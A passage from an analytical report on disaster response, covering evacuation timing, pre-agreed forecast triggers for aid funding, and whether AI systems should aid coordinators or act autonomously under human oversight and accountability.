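| Information reaches the sheriff | 90 | 30% |
| Sheriff decides | 20 | 7% |
| Staff write and send the message | 31 | 10% |
| Message reaches the household | 30 | 10% |
| Household checks and prepares | 43 | 14% |
| Household travels to safety | 90 | 30% |
| Total | 304 | 100% |

The total is rough because it adds typical times from different groups, but an instant decision would save about 7 per cent of it, less than half the time the household spends checking and preparing. For a family that could reach high ground in 15 minutes, the total would be 229 minutes and the saving would rise to 9 per cent. Of the people in the Butte County sample who evacuated that Sunday, 44 per cent left before the sheriff's message, and for them the saving would be smaller.

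An earlier order could also make people spend longer checking whether the danger is real. The National Academies report that people are more likely to act when they can see signs of the danger or see others responding. An order sent at the first indication of trouble reaches them before they can see either. If it came 20 minutes sooner but people spent 20 minutes longer checking, they would leave at the same time as before. An early order therefore needs to explain the danger particularly well, but the information needed to do that may not exist yet.

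### Would people obey a machine?

People might spend longer checking an evacuation order if they knew a machine had issued it. Japan's earthquake warnings are automatic and have had a modest effect on behaviour. In *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* (2019), Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues surveyed people who had received one of two warnings in 2018. Most had stayed still and braced themselves mentally instead of protecting themselves physically, though they considered the warning useful. This is not evidence that they distrusted machines, because the warnings gave them only a few seconds to act and the study did not compare automatic warnings with human ones.

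In another experiment, people trusted a machine too much. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes a test in which a robot guided volunteers to a room and the researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 volunteers followed the robot when the alarm sounded, although half had just watched it perform badly as a guide. But they were in an unfamiliar building with the robot in front of them, and following it meant only a short walk, whereas a family that follows an evacuation message on a phone has to abandon their house.

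Research on whether people trust advice from algorithms has had mixed results. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it had predicted better than a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants in both studies mostly made forecasts and estimates, and they were in no danger. If the results carry over to warnings, people might readily accept a machine's first evacuation order but trust the machine less after seeing it give a false alarm.

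A more direct experiment would give people the same evacuation message but attribute it to different sources, such as the county sheriff, an automatic system, or an automatic system whose warning the sheriff had confirmed. It would work best during real precautionary evacuations, where researchers could record when people left, but officials could not reasonably withhold the sheriff's name from half the residents.

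Even people who trust an AI system's warning will probably phone someone before leaving. If the system sends an evacuation order before officials know about it, a resident who calls 911 may reach a dispatcher who is unaware of the order, as callers from the World Trade Center did in 2001. Automatic warnings would therefore have to reach dispatchers and broadcasters no later than the public, with enough detail to answer questions.

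## Triggers agreed before the disaster

As Katrina approached, officials in New Orleans spent most of a day deciding who would be exempt from an evacuation order, a question they could have settled before any storm threatened. When approval is slow, officials can give it in advance by agreeing on a trigger, a measurable condition that, once met, starts an action or releases money without a new decision.

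Agreeing on a trigger early gives people months to argue about costs and exemptions while nobody is in danger, and to test a proposed threshold against past disasters. An official who follows the rule should get less blame for a false alarm, because the people who wrote the rule accepted that some would happen. A trigger can also be very simple. The islanders of Simeulue run to the hills after a strong earthquake, a rule they can follow without any equipment.

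Aid organisations have taken the idea of pre-agreed triggers furthest. In what they call anticipatory action, a forecast triggers aid before the disaster strikes, under a plan and funding already agreed.

### How forecast-based financing works

Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, describe a method that the Red Cross was piloting in Uganda and Togo. It has five steps:

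1. Choose the hazard and the actions. Planners list what might reduce the harm and cross out anything they couldn't finish in time. Nobody can dig a drainage canal on a two-day forecast, but a seasonal forecast gives a team time to clear an existing one.
2. Set a threshold for each action. Planners compare past forecasts with what happened and work out how likely a disaster must be before the action is worthwhile.
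3. Assign duties. A written procedure names the forecast, the action, its cost and who must carry it out.
4. Commit the money. A donor pays into a fund reserved for those actions. The German Red Cross provided €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo.
5. Act every time the forecast crosses the threshold.

A forecast achieves much less without the later steps. In 2008 and 2009, emergency responders in England and Wales received trial alerts of extreme rainfall. Of these, 86 per cent called the alerts useful, but only 59 per cent said they had done anything because of them. The responders were still working out their response plans.

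Early action can save a lot of time even when the forecast is vague. In 2008 the Red Cross in West Africa bought relief supplies after a seasonal forecast of heavy rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of 40.

### When is a forecast good enough?

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of a disaster once the forecast has crossed the threshold. Acting pays on average when

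p × L > C, or p > C / L

This is the rule for stopping trains in another form. In that rule, B was the benefit minus the cost of the action, so B + C equals L.

Planners can estimate p from the share of past alerts that were followed by a disaster. In a British example from Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, floods followed 9 of 36 rainfall advisories, or 25 per cent. If clearing drains after an advisory costs a council £2,000 and prevents £10,000 of damage when a flood comes, C / L is 20 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent chance of a flood, so the council should act. The table adds up the results over all 36 advisories, using invented costs.

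| Cost of acting | Total spent | Damage prevented in 9 floods | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 each time | £72,000 | £90,000 | £18,000 gained |
| £2,000, plus £1,000 to clear up after each false alarm | £99,000 | £90,000 | £9,000 lost |
| £4,000 each time | £144,000 | £90,000 | £54,000 lost |

Aid workers call the 27 occasions without a flood "acting in vain". If each costs an extra amount D, the rule becomes

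p > (C + D) / (L + D)

With D at £1,000 the threshold rises to 27 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance is no longer enough.

In the first row, the council acts in vain three times out of four and still benefits overall, but few officials would be comfortable with that record. The British responders said that raising awareness was the only feasible action if fewer than 70 per cent of alerts came true. This may have been rational, because D includes damage to their reputation. In southern Africa, farmers planted less land after a forecast of drought for the 1998 El Niño. The drought never came, and there was a public backlash.

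The rule also produces a gain only on average. If each alert has a 25 per cent chance of coming true, independently of the others, there is a 24 per cent chance that the first five will all be false alarms, so a fund with enough money for five actions could be empty before the first flood. The formula assumes that the action works and that people can put a price on what they would lose.

### Somalia, 2011

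The UN declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011, after 11 months of warnings, one of which predicted famine three months ahead. According to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, donors had provided only 47 per cent of the UN's request for Somalia during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the declaration, they had given more than the full original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the UN nearly doubled its request. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis had caused about 258,000 deaths.

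The people who controlled the money had the information, so poor communication was not the main problem. Reviews blamed long debates over strategy, donors' reluctance to spend on something likely but uncertain, fear of acting in vain, and the lack of anyone responsible for acting on a warning. A fund with a trigger agreed in advance addresses all four problems.

Funding was only one of the problems. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism laws made others wary of working there. Earlier funding would have bought more food, but agencies would still have had to deliver it despite these obstacles.

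### Bangladesh, 2020

The Jamuna river in northern Bangladesh floods in most years. In 2020 the UN tested a plan to pay for help there before a severe flood, with money from its Central Emergency Response Fund. The plan had two triggers:

- Readiness: a global model gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days, with ten days' notice.
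- Activation: Bangladesh's own five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains that planners based the height of the second trigger on surveys in flood-prone villages. Surveyors had measured yards and floors and asked residents when they would leave. Residents said they left when water covered the floor, which happened about 1 metre above the danger level. Planners then lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres to allow for errors in the forecast.

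| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The UN's emergency relief coordinator approves the plan in advance |
| 4 July | The forecast reaches the readiness trigger, and the fund releases money within 4 hours |
| 11 July | The forecast reaches the activation trigger |
| 14 July | The first households receive cash |
| 16 July | The river peaks at the main gauge |
| 22 July | The most common date for the flood to peak in the villages |
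| 30 July | The last households receive cash |

The approval date comes from the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. According to the World Food Programme, which distributed the cash, the fund released $5.2 million to three UN agencies. It was the fund's fastest allocation ever. In the 2019 floods, the fund's cash reached households 100 days after the peak.

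Approval no longer caused much of the delay, since releasing the money took less than 2 per cent of the ten days between the readiness trigger and the first payment. In the week between the two triggers, the agency started phoning households, because the COVID-19 pandemic made it hard to visit them. It reached 38,000 of the 40,000 on its lists and paid 23,434. It could not pay most of the others quickly because they had no active account with bKash, the only mobile-money company it had time to hire.

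### Did the early cash help?

The missing bKash accounts gave researchers a comparison group for evaluating the scheme. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households due to receive the cash with 2,235 on the same lists that had no working bKash account. Each payment was 4,500 taka, enough to feed a household for about two weeks. The main phone survey took place 10 to 12 weeks later.

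| Outcome | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Moved livestock before the flood peaked | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey five months after the payments, in which people had to recall what happened in July. Other results were weaker. At three months, the transfer had no clear effect on what adults ate, on borrowing, or on money from relatives. By five months, adults in the paid households were eating better, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

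Households were not assigned to the two groups at random. Those with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have differed in ways the survey didn't record. Seeing neighbours get money could also have made the unpaid households less satisfied. More importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show whether the same money would have done as much good a month later.

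In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum at different times. In both countries, one group got it within days of the flood's peak. A second group got it a month later in Bangladesh and a month and a half later in Nepal, and a third group in Bangladesh waited two months.

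Before the later groups were paid, households that received cash early scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet. They also had fewer symptoms of depression and were more satisfied with their lives. Once the second group was paid, these differences disappeared and did not return in the last survey. Early cash therefore helped families for a few weeks and did not leave them worse off later, but there is no sign that it improved their longer-term prospects. Neither this study nor the one from 2020 measured deaths.

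The Nepalese trial also shows that a forecast trigger doesn't guarantee early help. The river reached the trigger on 8 October 2022 and peaked the next day, and the first cash arrived on 11 October. The relief was quick, but it came after the flood peaked, even though the money and the recipients had been agreed beforehand. In both countries the programme chose its recipients before the flood, so the trial could not test whether acting on a forecast sends more money to people who turn out not to need it.

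Studies elsewhere have had similar results. In north-east Nigeria, CGIAR's *Acting before disaster strikes* reports that households randomly chosen to receive cash before a flood took more precautions and invested more than those paid after the peak. A review of 16 studies, described by the Anticipation Hub, found that better food consumption was the most consistent benefit, though some of the studies were only simple comparisons made afterwards. Mercy Corps (2026) attributes the advantage to timing, because families paid early can buy food before prices rise and avoid expensive loans. The best time to pay is less obvious for droughts. *The Earlier the Better* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) points out that poor farming families may reasonably want to consume more in some seasons than in others.

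Despite these results, donors still provide most aid money after a disaster has struck. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a finding that only about 12 per cent of disaster funding over two decades went towards reducing risk beforehand, mostly for long-term work such as flood defences. Estimates from the early 2020s commonly put anticipatory action at less than 1 per cent of humanitarian spending.

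### When the trigger is wrong

Wherever a threshold is set, some people will suffer just below it. On 29 June 2020, three days after the UN approved its plan for Bangladesh, a first flood wave rose above the trigger level and stayed there for 39 hours. The plan required a forecast of 72 hours, so the wave did not meet the trigger.

Malawi had a much worse experience with drought insurance. It paid a premium of about $5 million to African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose policies pay out when a computer model estimates that drought has affected enough people. In 2016 the government declared an emergency, and about 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that drought had affected roughly 20,000 people, so the policy paid nothing. ActionAid reports in *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017) that the model had assumed a slower-growing type of maize than many farmers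 were planting. After the agency corrected this, it agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money did not arrive until January 2017.

A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. The World Bank's pandemic insurance would pay for Ebola only if at least 20 people died in a second country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but only a few died in Uganda. The insurance paid nothing, although a separate cash fund in the same scheme did pay out. Investors had wanted a condition that was easy to verify, but deaths abroad were a poor measure of what Congo needed.

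Even an accurate forecast for a river can be wrong for a village. Hassan compared the unions, the smallest units of local government, that the Bangladeshi plan's flood tool had picked out with those on the national forecasting centre's flood map.

| District | Unions picked by the plan's tool | Unions on the national map |
|---|---|---|
| Bogra | 13 | 8 |
| Gaibandha | 15 | 11 |
| Jamalpur | 55 | 39 |
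| Kurigram | 24 | 41 |
| Sirajganj | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 133 | 129 |

The totals nearly match only because the differences between districts cancel out. In Kurigram, the tool picked 17 fewer unions than the map did. The map is an estimate too, and Hassan says that only a field survey could show which was right. About 81 per cent of recipients said the flood had affected them severely, and another 18 per cent said slightly, so little of the cash went to people who had escaped the flood. But the survey covered only recipients, so it doesn't measure how many affected people the tool missed.

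Thresholds also go out of date. The plan's designers meant the activation trigger for a flood that comes about once in ten years, but the river passed that level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests climate change and silt in the channel as possible reasons. If such floods become common, a fund sized for one payment a decade will soon run out.

### Who may override the rule?

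When a trigger fails, people press for exceptions. Malawi got its money because the insurer agreed to review its model, and leaving the mistake uncorrected would have been hard to defend. But if donors expect to reopen every decision, they lose the speed the trigger was supposed to provide.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also expect that someone who has recently acted in vain will be reluctant to take the risk again, even though one false alarm is little evidence about whether the next forecast is right. Their method would let a fund be stricter early in its budget period and more generous near the end. That may be sensible budgeting, but two families facing the same flood risk could be treated differently because of the date.

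In Bangladesh, the senior UN official could call a meeting once the forecast reached a trigger, but the agencies could start work without waiting for the meeting. The trigger still required some judgement because the five-day forecast could not show whether the water would stay high for three days. The monitoring team therefore checked other models before confirming that the trigger had been met. A reasonable compromise would let officials release money when a trigger has missed an obvious disaster, but not block a payment once the forecast has reached the trigger. Releasing cash by mistake costs money, but in this case the money still goes to poor families.

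Like autonomous action, a trigger requires no new human decision when the moment comes. The automatic braking of trains before an earthquake is an example of both. People who agree on a trigger choose the condition, the action and the spending limit in advance, and they can be asked to defend those choices later. A machine with wider discretion would make at least some of those choices during the emergency. Better forecasts, including those from AI, could make a trigger take effect earlier without changing who makes the choices.

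### Could a trigger order an evacuation?

The lack of thresholds may have slowed the decision at Oroville Dam, though Sorensen and Mileti infer this from earlier research. All three counties had a general emergency plan, but none had thresholds, a warning plan for that hazard, or messages written in advance.

The earlier estimates give a rough idea of what a threshold could have been. A typical household that waited for the official warning needed an estimated 194 minutes from the sheriff's decision to reach safety. The erosion was advancing at 30 feet an hour, so it would have covered 97 feet in that time. A household only 15 minutes from high ground needed 119 minutes, enough time for about 60 feet of erosion. When the sheriff gave the order, about 30 feet remained.

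At a steady rate, the erosion would have reached the 60-foot mark at about 2:50 pm and the 97-foot mark at about 1:35, before the geologists had begun to worry. The rate probably wasn't steady, and nobody could have known the rate before water first ran over that hillside. But the main spillway had failed five days earlier, and the sheriff had twice told residents to prepare for a possible evacuation, so engineers had some time to agree on a distance at which he should order one.

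Thomas Cova and colleagues describe a similar method for wildfires in *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Trigger Points Using Fire Spread Modeling and GIS* (2005). They start with the time a community needs to evacuate and work outwards to draw a line around it on the map. When the fire crosses that line, the people inside should leave. The method is less reliable when embers can start new fires far ahead of the main fire, as they did in Paradise.

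Evacuation is a harder case than cash because acting in vain costs much more. Suppose the Oroville evacuation cost $100 for each of 188,000 people, or $18.8 million, and would have saved 100 lives if the spillway had failed. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so C / L is about 2 per cent. A sheriff who ordered an evacuation every time the probability of failure was exactly 2 per cent would, on average, do so unnecessarily 49 times out of 50. The calculation leaves out people who die on the road and those who stay at home next time because of the false alarm. These harms could justify a much higher threshold, but nobody knows how much higher.

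It also matters who has the authority to act on a trigger. At Oroville, most of the delay came before the sheriff heard about the erosion, so a trigger would have saved more time if the geologists could act on it than if only he could. But he would have had to let them order an evacuation without asking him.

In Altadena, the county could have agreed beforehand that one confirmed burning building west of Lake Avenue was enough to alert the surrounding zones. If a dispatcher had received that confirmation at 12:55 am and the alert had still taken 25 minutes to send, it would have gone out at 1:20 am, about two hours sooner than it did. If the county had accepted unconfirmed 911 calls as a trigger, the alert could have gone out before 11:30 pm, but with a greater risk of a false alarm.

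## AI as an aid to coordination or as an independent actor

A trigger agreed in advance works only if planners can reduce the danger to a measurable condition. Artificial intelligence can also handle photographs, phone calls and written reports, which don't fit a simple threshold. Agencies can use it to aid coordination while people keep the authority to act, or they can let it order an evacuation or send an ambulance itself. Often the same software could do either, depending on whether a person has to approve what it proposes.

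SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Union's crisis managers, distinguishes three levels of control. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts within set limits while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts without routine supervision. Having a human on the loop still allows autonomous action, because nobody approves each step.

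### What AI does at each step

| Step | What AI does | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds smoke in camera pictures and heat in satellite data | In use, with newer satellite services on trial |
| Assessment | Forecasts weather and floods; maps damage from the air | In use |
| Notification | Sorts emergency calls; merges reports from several sources | Some use, many pilots |
| Decision | Recommends or orders evacuations | Simulations and proposals |
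| Dissemination | Drafts and translates alerts | Translation in use |
| Receipt and start of action | Answers residents' questions through chatbots | In use, with little evidence that people leave sooner |
| Movement | Plans routes; allocates vehicles and supplies | Products on sale; systems that span many agencies are proposals |

In RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), the researchers Jessica Jensen and Glen Woodbury say they expected to find a few dozen AI products that could help with disasters, but found 1,179. But Jensen cites a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory study that found very few American emergency managers had or used AI products. She thinks many have begun experimenting with them since, but her evidence is anecdotal.

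AI has had its best results in forecasting. According to SAPEA, AI models can beat the best conventional ones at forecasts up to ten days ahead, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. In a preliminary comparison of the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami put the average five-day track error of Google DeepMind's model at 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American model. Better forecasts give officials more time to prepare, but only help if officials act on them. Before Katrina, forecasters projected a track close to New Orleans 56 hours before landfall, but the mandatory evacuation order came 35 hours after that forecast.

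The evidence on fire detection is weaker, and much of it comes from vendors. In *How AI, tech, and policy can stop the wildfire crisis*, Rubin reports that Sonia Kastner, who runs the camera company Pano AI, says its system lets firefighters act "within moments, instead of hours". In a 2023 trial on California's public camera network, the people running it said the software had found 77 fires before anyone called 911. That figure doesn't show how many fires the software missed, or how much smaller those 77 were when crews arrived than they would otherwise have been.

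Finding a new fire is also a different problem from tracking a known one. Commanders at the Eaton Fire knew about it early but lost track of its spread. The Los Angeles County Fire Department has since adopted FireGuard, which maps fires from military satellite data. It is also testing a service from the company OroraTech, which it hopes will show where embers land when aircraft can't fly. If such a service had shown commanders the first confirmed burning building west of Lake Avenue, it could have saved up to 83 of the 150 minutes before the alert. But that would have required a satellite overhead and someone watching the data.

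*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), by Stig Blomberg and colleagues, reports a trial in Copenhagen of software that flagged emergency calls in which someone's heart might have stopped. Dispatchers saw an alert for a randomly chosen half of the flagged calls. They recognised 93.1 per cent of the confirmed cardiac arrests in calls with an alert and 90.5 per cent in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

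This trial supports both sides of the argument. On its own, the software caught 85 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests, while unaided dispatchers caught 77.5 per cent, so relying on people to act on its alerts may have lost some of that advantage. But only 17.8 per cent of the software's alarms were correct, compared with 55.8 per cent of the dispatchers'. If it had sent an ambulance after every alarm, there would have been more than four needless trips for each real cardiac arrest. That might be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances, but probably not where other patients are already waiting for one.

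AI saves time more clearly in translation. The US National Weather Service said in 2023 that AI had cut the time needed to translate a warning from an hour to ten minutes. In April 2025 the service's contract with its supplier lapsed, and the automatic translations stopped for several weeks. Tina Comes, who chaired the SAPEA review, raises a similar concern in UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*. She says European agencies often depend on technology from elsewhere, which could suddenly become unavailable.

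### The case for AI as an aid

The case for keeping people in charge rests partly on AI's limits. SAPEA finds that AI performs best on hazards that recur often in similar settings, and on large volumes of standard data. It does worse when the situation differs from its training data, and it may be overconfident when it is wrong. Disasters are rare, and climate change makes old records a less reliable guide. SAPEA recommends combining AI forecasts with conventional models, which often handle unprecedented events better.

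Some decisions also have no correct answer for a system to learn. SAPEA describes two methods that used the same data to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Many of the communes that one method ranked as most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable on the other. An AI system that sent food according to either ranking would be applying someone's choice of how to define vulnerability.

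People can use AI to help with judgements like these without leaving the judgements to it. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" that the humanitarian organisation iMMAP has piloted. The system scans many sources, compares the evidence, and offers several interpretations with a confidence level for each. Analysts check its work at critical stages. The paper says the system reduced mental overload and made judgements easier to trace, but it gives no figures, and all three authors work for iMMAP. A useful trial would measure how long analysts took to understand a situation correctly with and without the system.

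Agencies may also have reasons not to share information, and a better summary won't remove those. Springer Nature Communities' *Wildfires Don't Just Need Better Prediction* summarises a 2026 paper by Debnath, Shafran and Waichman on simultaneous wildfires. Local commanders have an incentive to ask for more crews and engines than they need, because other areas bear much of the burden of sending them. These excess requests make the region as a whole less prepared, even though they help each area prepare.

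Suppose a region has 30 fire engines, and one county needs 20 while another needs 10. If both report honestly, each gets what it needs. If the second county also asks for 20 and the region divides the engines in proportion to requests, each gets 15. The first county is then five short, and five engines stand idle in the second.

Debnath and his co-authors propose a conceptual framework, not a system ready for use. It starts with a hierarchy that sets goals for the whole region. Software agents at local, regional and state level would then learn to allocate resources, all earning the same reward for reducing total damage and cost. People would still oversee them. In the example, a shared reward would not help if the software still relied on the second county's request for 20 engines. The software would need its own information about the fires, or the region would have to charge counties for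 engines they leave idle, which it could do without AI.

AI tools can create coordination problems of their own. Jensen says most of the products in the RAND study do one narrow job and don't connect to each other, so an agency has to buy and maintain several. Nearly all need a steady internet connection, which disasters often cut first. RAND's *Tech Can Avert Catastrophic Fires. What’s Missing Is Coordination* (January 2026) proposed a neutral federal body to set shared standards for wildfire technology, help agencies test it and help pay for it.

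### What tests of more independent systems measured

Some researchers think the answer to all these separate tools is another AI system that directs them. Researchers call such systems agentic, meaning that they plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a "Disaster Copilot", which works in four stages:

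1. A central planner, built on a large language model, receives a request and splits it into tasks.
2. It sends each task to a specialised program, such as one for floods, damage or logistics.
3. Each program chooses a suitable model and returns its result in a standard format.
4. The planner combines the results, passes them to other programs that need them, and reports to the user.

Connecting ten tools through a central planner takes ten links, compared with up to 45 if they all exchange data directly, but all ten lose contact with each other if the planner fails.

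Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined hurricane near Houston. A responder uploads drone pictures of a bridge, the system classifies it as impassable, and other programs automatically calculate new routes for rescue teams and convoys. That saves several phone calls, but the scenario omits the possibility that the bridge is passable and the convoy takes a longer route unnecessarily. Their plan begins with an observer stage, in which staff compare the system's forecasts with their own and practise overruling it. People would keep final authority throughout.

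*Agentic AI for Crisis Informatics* (Thorat, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system "capable of independent reasoning and action", but leaves testing to future work. In *LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Evacuation Coordination via Episodic Memory and Cognitive Task Analysis*, Sultimov, Volkov and colleagues simulate an evacuation in which an AI "Commander" monitors a wildfire and the traffic and issues routing decisions. Simulated residents see what their neighbours are doing before choosing how to leave. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone obeys, but the designers still decide how the residents behave. *CREW-Wildfire* (2025) cautions that most earlier demonstrations of cooperating language models used few agents and let them see everything, so it was unclear whether such systems could cope with realistic problems.

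A direct comparison between a machine and people comes from Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*. They trained software on tweets and on satellite and drone pictures of past disasters. It then had to label five items in a row:

1. Is this tweet, with its picture, informative about the disaster?
2. What kind of need or aid does it concern?
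3. How severe is the damage in it?
4. Does this satellite image show major damage?
5. Does this drone image show a destroyed building?

A separate image or text classifier gave the software a confidence score for each possible answer. The software earned 1 point for a correct label and lost 5 for a wrong one, which also ended the sequence. It could also ask for more data, but lost 1 point each time it did. The researchers gave similar sequences to 61 people with experience of disasters, but did not show them the classifiers' scores.

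| Who chose the labels | Number of people | Correct labels | Asked for more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals in rescue or relief ("stakeholders") | 12 | 65% | 12% |
| Volunteers | 30 | 61% | 12% |
| People affected by a disaster | 19 | 66% | 10% |
| Classifier's top choice, with no further training | | 82% | |
| Trained software | | 88% | 0% |

The software labelled this material better than the participants did. If errors were independent, it would get all five labels right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the professionals. But the task had little to do with managing a disaster. People who had only lived through a disaster did as well as the professionals, which suggests that professional knowledge wasn't much use. The five items came at random from the data, so they did not form one unfolding emergency. Asking for more data brought up a different item,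 whereas a real commander would ask for a second look at the same building.

The labels gave the software an advantage. To simplify the categories, the researchers counted mild damage in a tweet as "little or no damage", but minor damage in a satellite image as "major damage". Software can learn such conventions from thousands of examples, while a person with a short tutorial might give a sensible answer that is marked wrong. The classifier for drone pictures found only 47 per cent of the images that showed destroyed buildings, which would be a serious weakness if rescuers relied on it to decide where to search.

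Dcruz and colleagues report that the software earned a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 sequences, but that its average score was 1.4. These results can't both be right, because that many perfect scores would make the average at least 4.6. The 1.4 average fits the reported 88 per cent accuracy much better. The study also measured correct labels rather than time, so it doesn't show whether the software would speed up a response.

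### One AI in place of many agencies

None of these proposals puts an AI system in sole charge, but the coordination delays at Oroville and Altadena could be taken as an argument for doing so. If warnings arrive late because one agency has the information, another has the authority and a third has the vehicles, an AI system with authority over all three would not have to wait for anyone.

The next table tests that idea on cases from earlier sections, assuming that the system worked as intended and that the law allowed it to act.

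| Case | What held up the response | What one AI in charge might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Oroville, 2017 | Geologists' worry took 90 minutes to reach the sheriff | Up to 110 minutes saved, with a camera on the hillside and an agreed threshold |
| New Orleans, 2005 | No settled exemptions, few drivers, no shelters ready | Buses matched to shelters, if towns had agreed to open them |
| Manchester, 2017 | Crews waited elsewhere; few ambulances were free | Stretchers and crews sent sooner, with the same shortage of ambulances |
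| Paradise, 2018 | Fire moved faster than the roads could clear | Perhaps a better order of departure |
| Altadena, 2025 | Paramedics' report never reached commanders | Nearly two hours saved, if it had received the report |
| Bunia, 2026 | The local machine could not detect the virus | Samples sent to Kinshasa three to seven days sooner, if it had doubted the negative result |

The system would have had the missing information only if people had recorded it in a form it could use. The Altadena paramedics made a report, so software that transcribed every emergency channel might have picked it up. One person can't follow 20 channels at once. At Oroville, the crucial information was the growing unease of a few geologists on a hillside with poor mobile reception, so the system might not have received it. In Aceh in 2004, there was no time for anyone to collect information from elsewhere.

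People might not have obeyed an AI system's orders either. Residents check orders before following them, and may check an AI system's more carefully. Responders can also refuse orders, as a firefighter in the North Tower did when the police gave one. Authority over a bus company does not oblige its drivers to enter a city that others are evacuating. In New Orleans, an AI system could have dispatched the volunteer drivers sooner, but it could not have made more drivers volunteer.

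The fairest comparison for an autonomous AI system is with one person who has the same authority and information. If the Altadena commanders had received the paramedics' report, they could have saved most of those two hours themselves. A coordination aid can pass on such a report and leave the decision to the commanders. An autonomous system would add more where there are too many reports for people to read, or where the plan has to change every few minutes.

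Agencies would also have to hand over their authority before the disaster, because the system Debnath et al. propose requires an agreed hierarchy. The hardest negotiation would therefore come before the software could do anything. Once agencies have agreed who can move whose engines, a human coordinator could use that agreement too. A proponent could reply that politicians should simply start negotiating now, but then the time saved would come from both the agreement and the AI, and it would be wrong to credit all of it to the AI.

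Putting everything under one system removes some protection against mistakes. Suppose three agencies watch for a hazard and each independently misses it 10 per cent of the time, so that all three miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. A single AI system that misses it 2 per cent of the time is much better than any one agency, but 20 times as likely to miss it as all three together. Real agencies are never fully independent, because they share phone lines and forecasts, and spotting a danger doesn't help if the agency that spots it can't act. A sensible compromise would be to have several bodies watching for danger and one clear route to a decision.

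Even Scotti di Uccio, who thinks emergencies now develop faster than people can respond, prefers several specialised AI systems to one central system, which he calls a single point of failure. If one specialised system broke down, the others could keep working.

### Who answers for a mistake

Sheriff Kory Honea ordered the evacuation below Oroville Dam for a flood that never came. The people who had left home knew he had given the order. He could explain his reasons, and as an elected official he could lose his job over the decision. If an AI system gave the order, responsibility could fall on the agency that deployed it, the company that built it, or the person supervising it. Scotti di Uccio asks who would be legally responsible for a flawed recommendation during a flood evacuation, but doesn't answer the question.

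Dcruz and colleagues cite scholars who think it unreasonable to hold either the users or the manufacturer of such a system fully accountable, because neither can predict what it will do. That seems a better reason to withhold authority from the system than to excuse the people who grant it. An agency could accept liability beforehand for anything the system does within the limits of its authority, much as employers do for their staff. The manufacturer could still be liable to the agency for defects.

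Blaming the supervisor is often unfair. If a system takes an action every ten seconds and a person needs a minute to check one, that person can check only one action in six. SAPEA notes that human control means little if the person can't understand or question the advice. People may also trust a machine too readily, and those who rely on it may lose the skills they need to correct it.

An AI system could make some inquiries easier. Field staff and commanders at the Eaton Fire remembered the same phone call differently. Software could record every report it received and every order it sent, and investigators might even be able to rerun the software on the same data. The record would show what the system did and when, but it might not show why, especially if the system wrote its explanation afterwards.

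The EU's AI Act treats some of these uses as high-risk: classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatching crews, and triaging patients. SAPEA reads the act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks, even when time is short. The act requires that people can monitor such systems and intervene, so keeping a human on the loop might still be lawful. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

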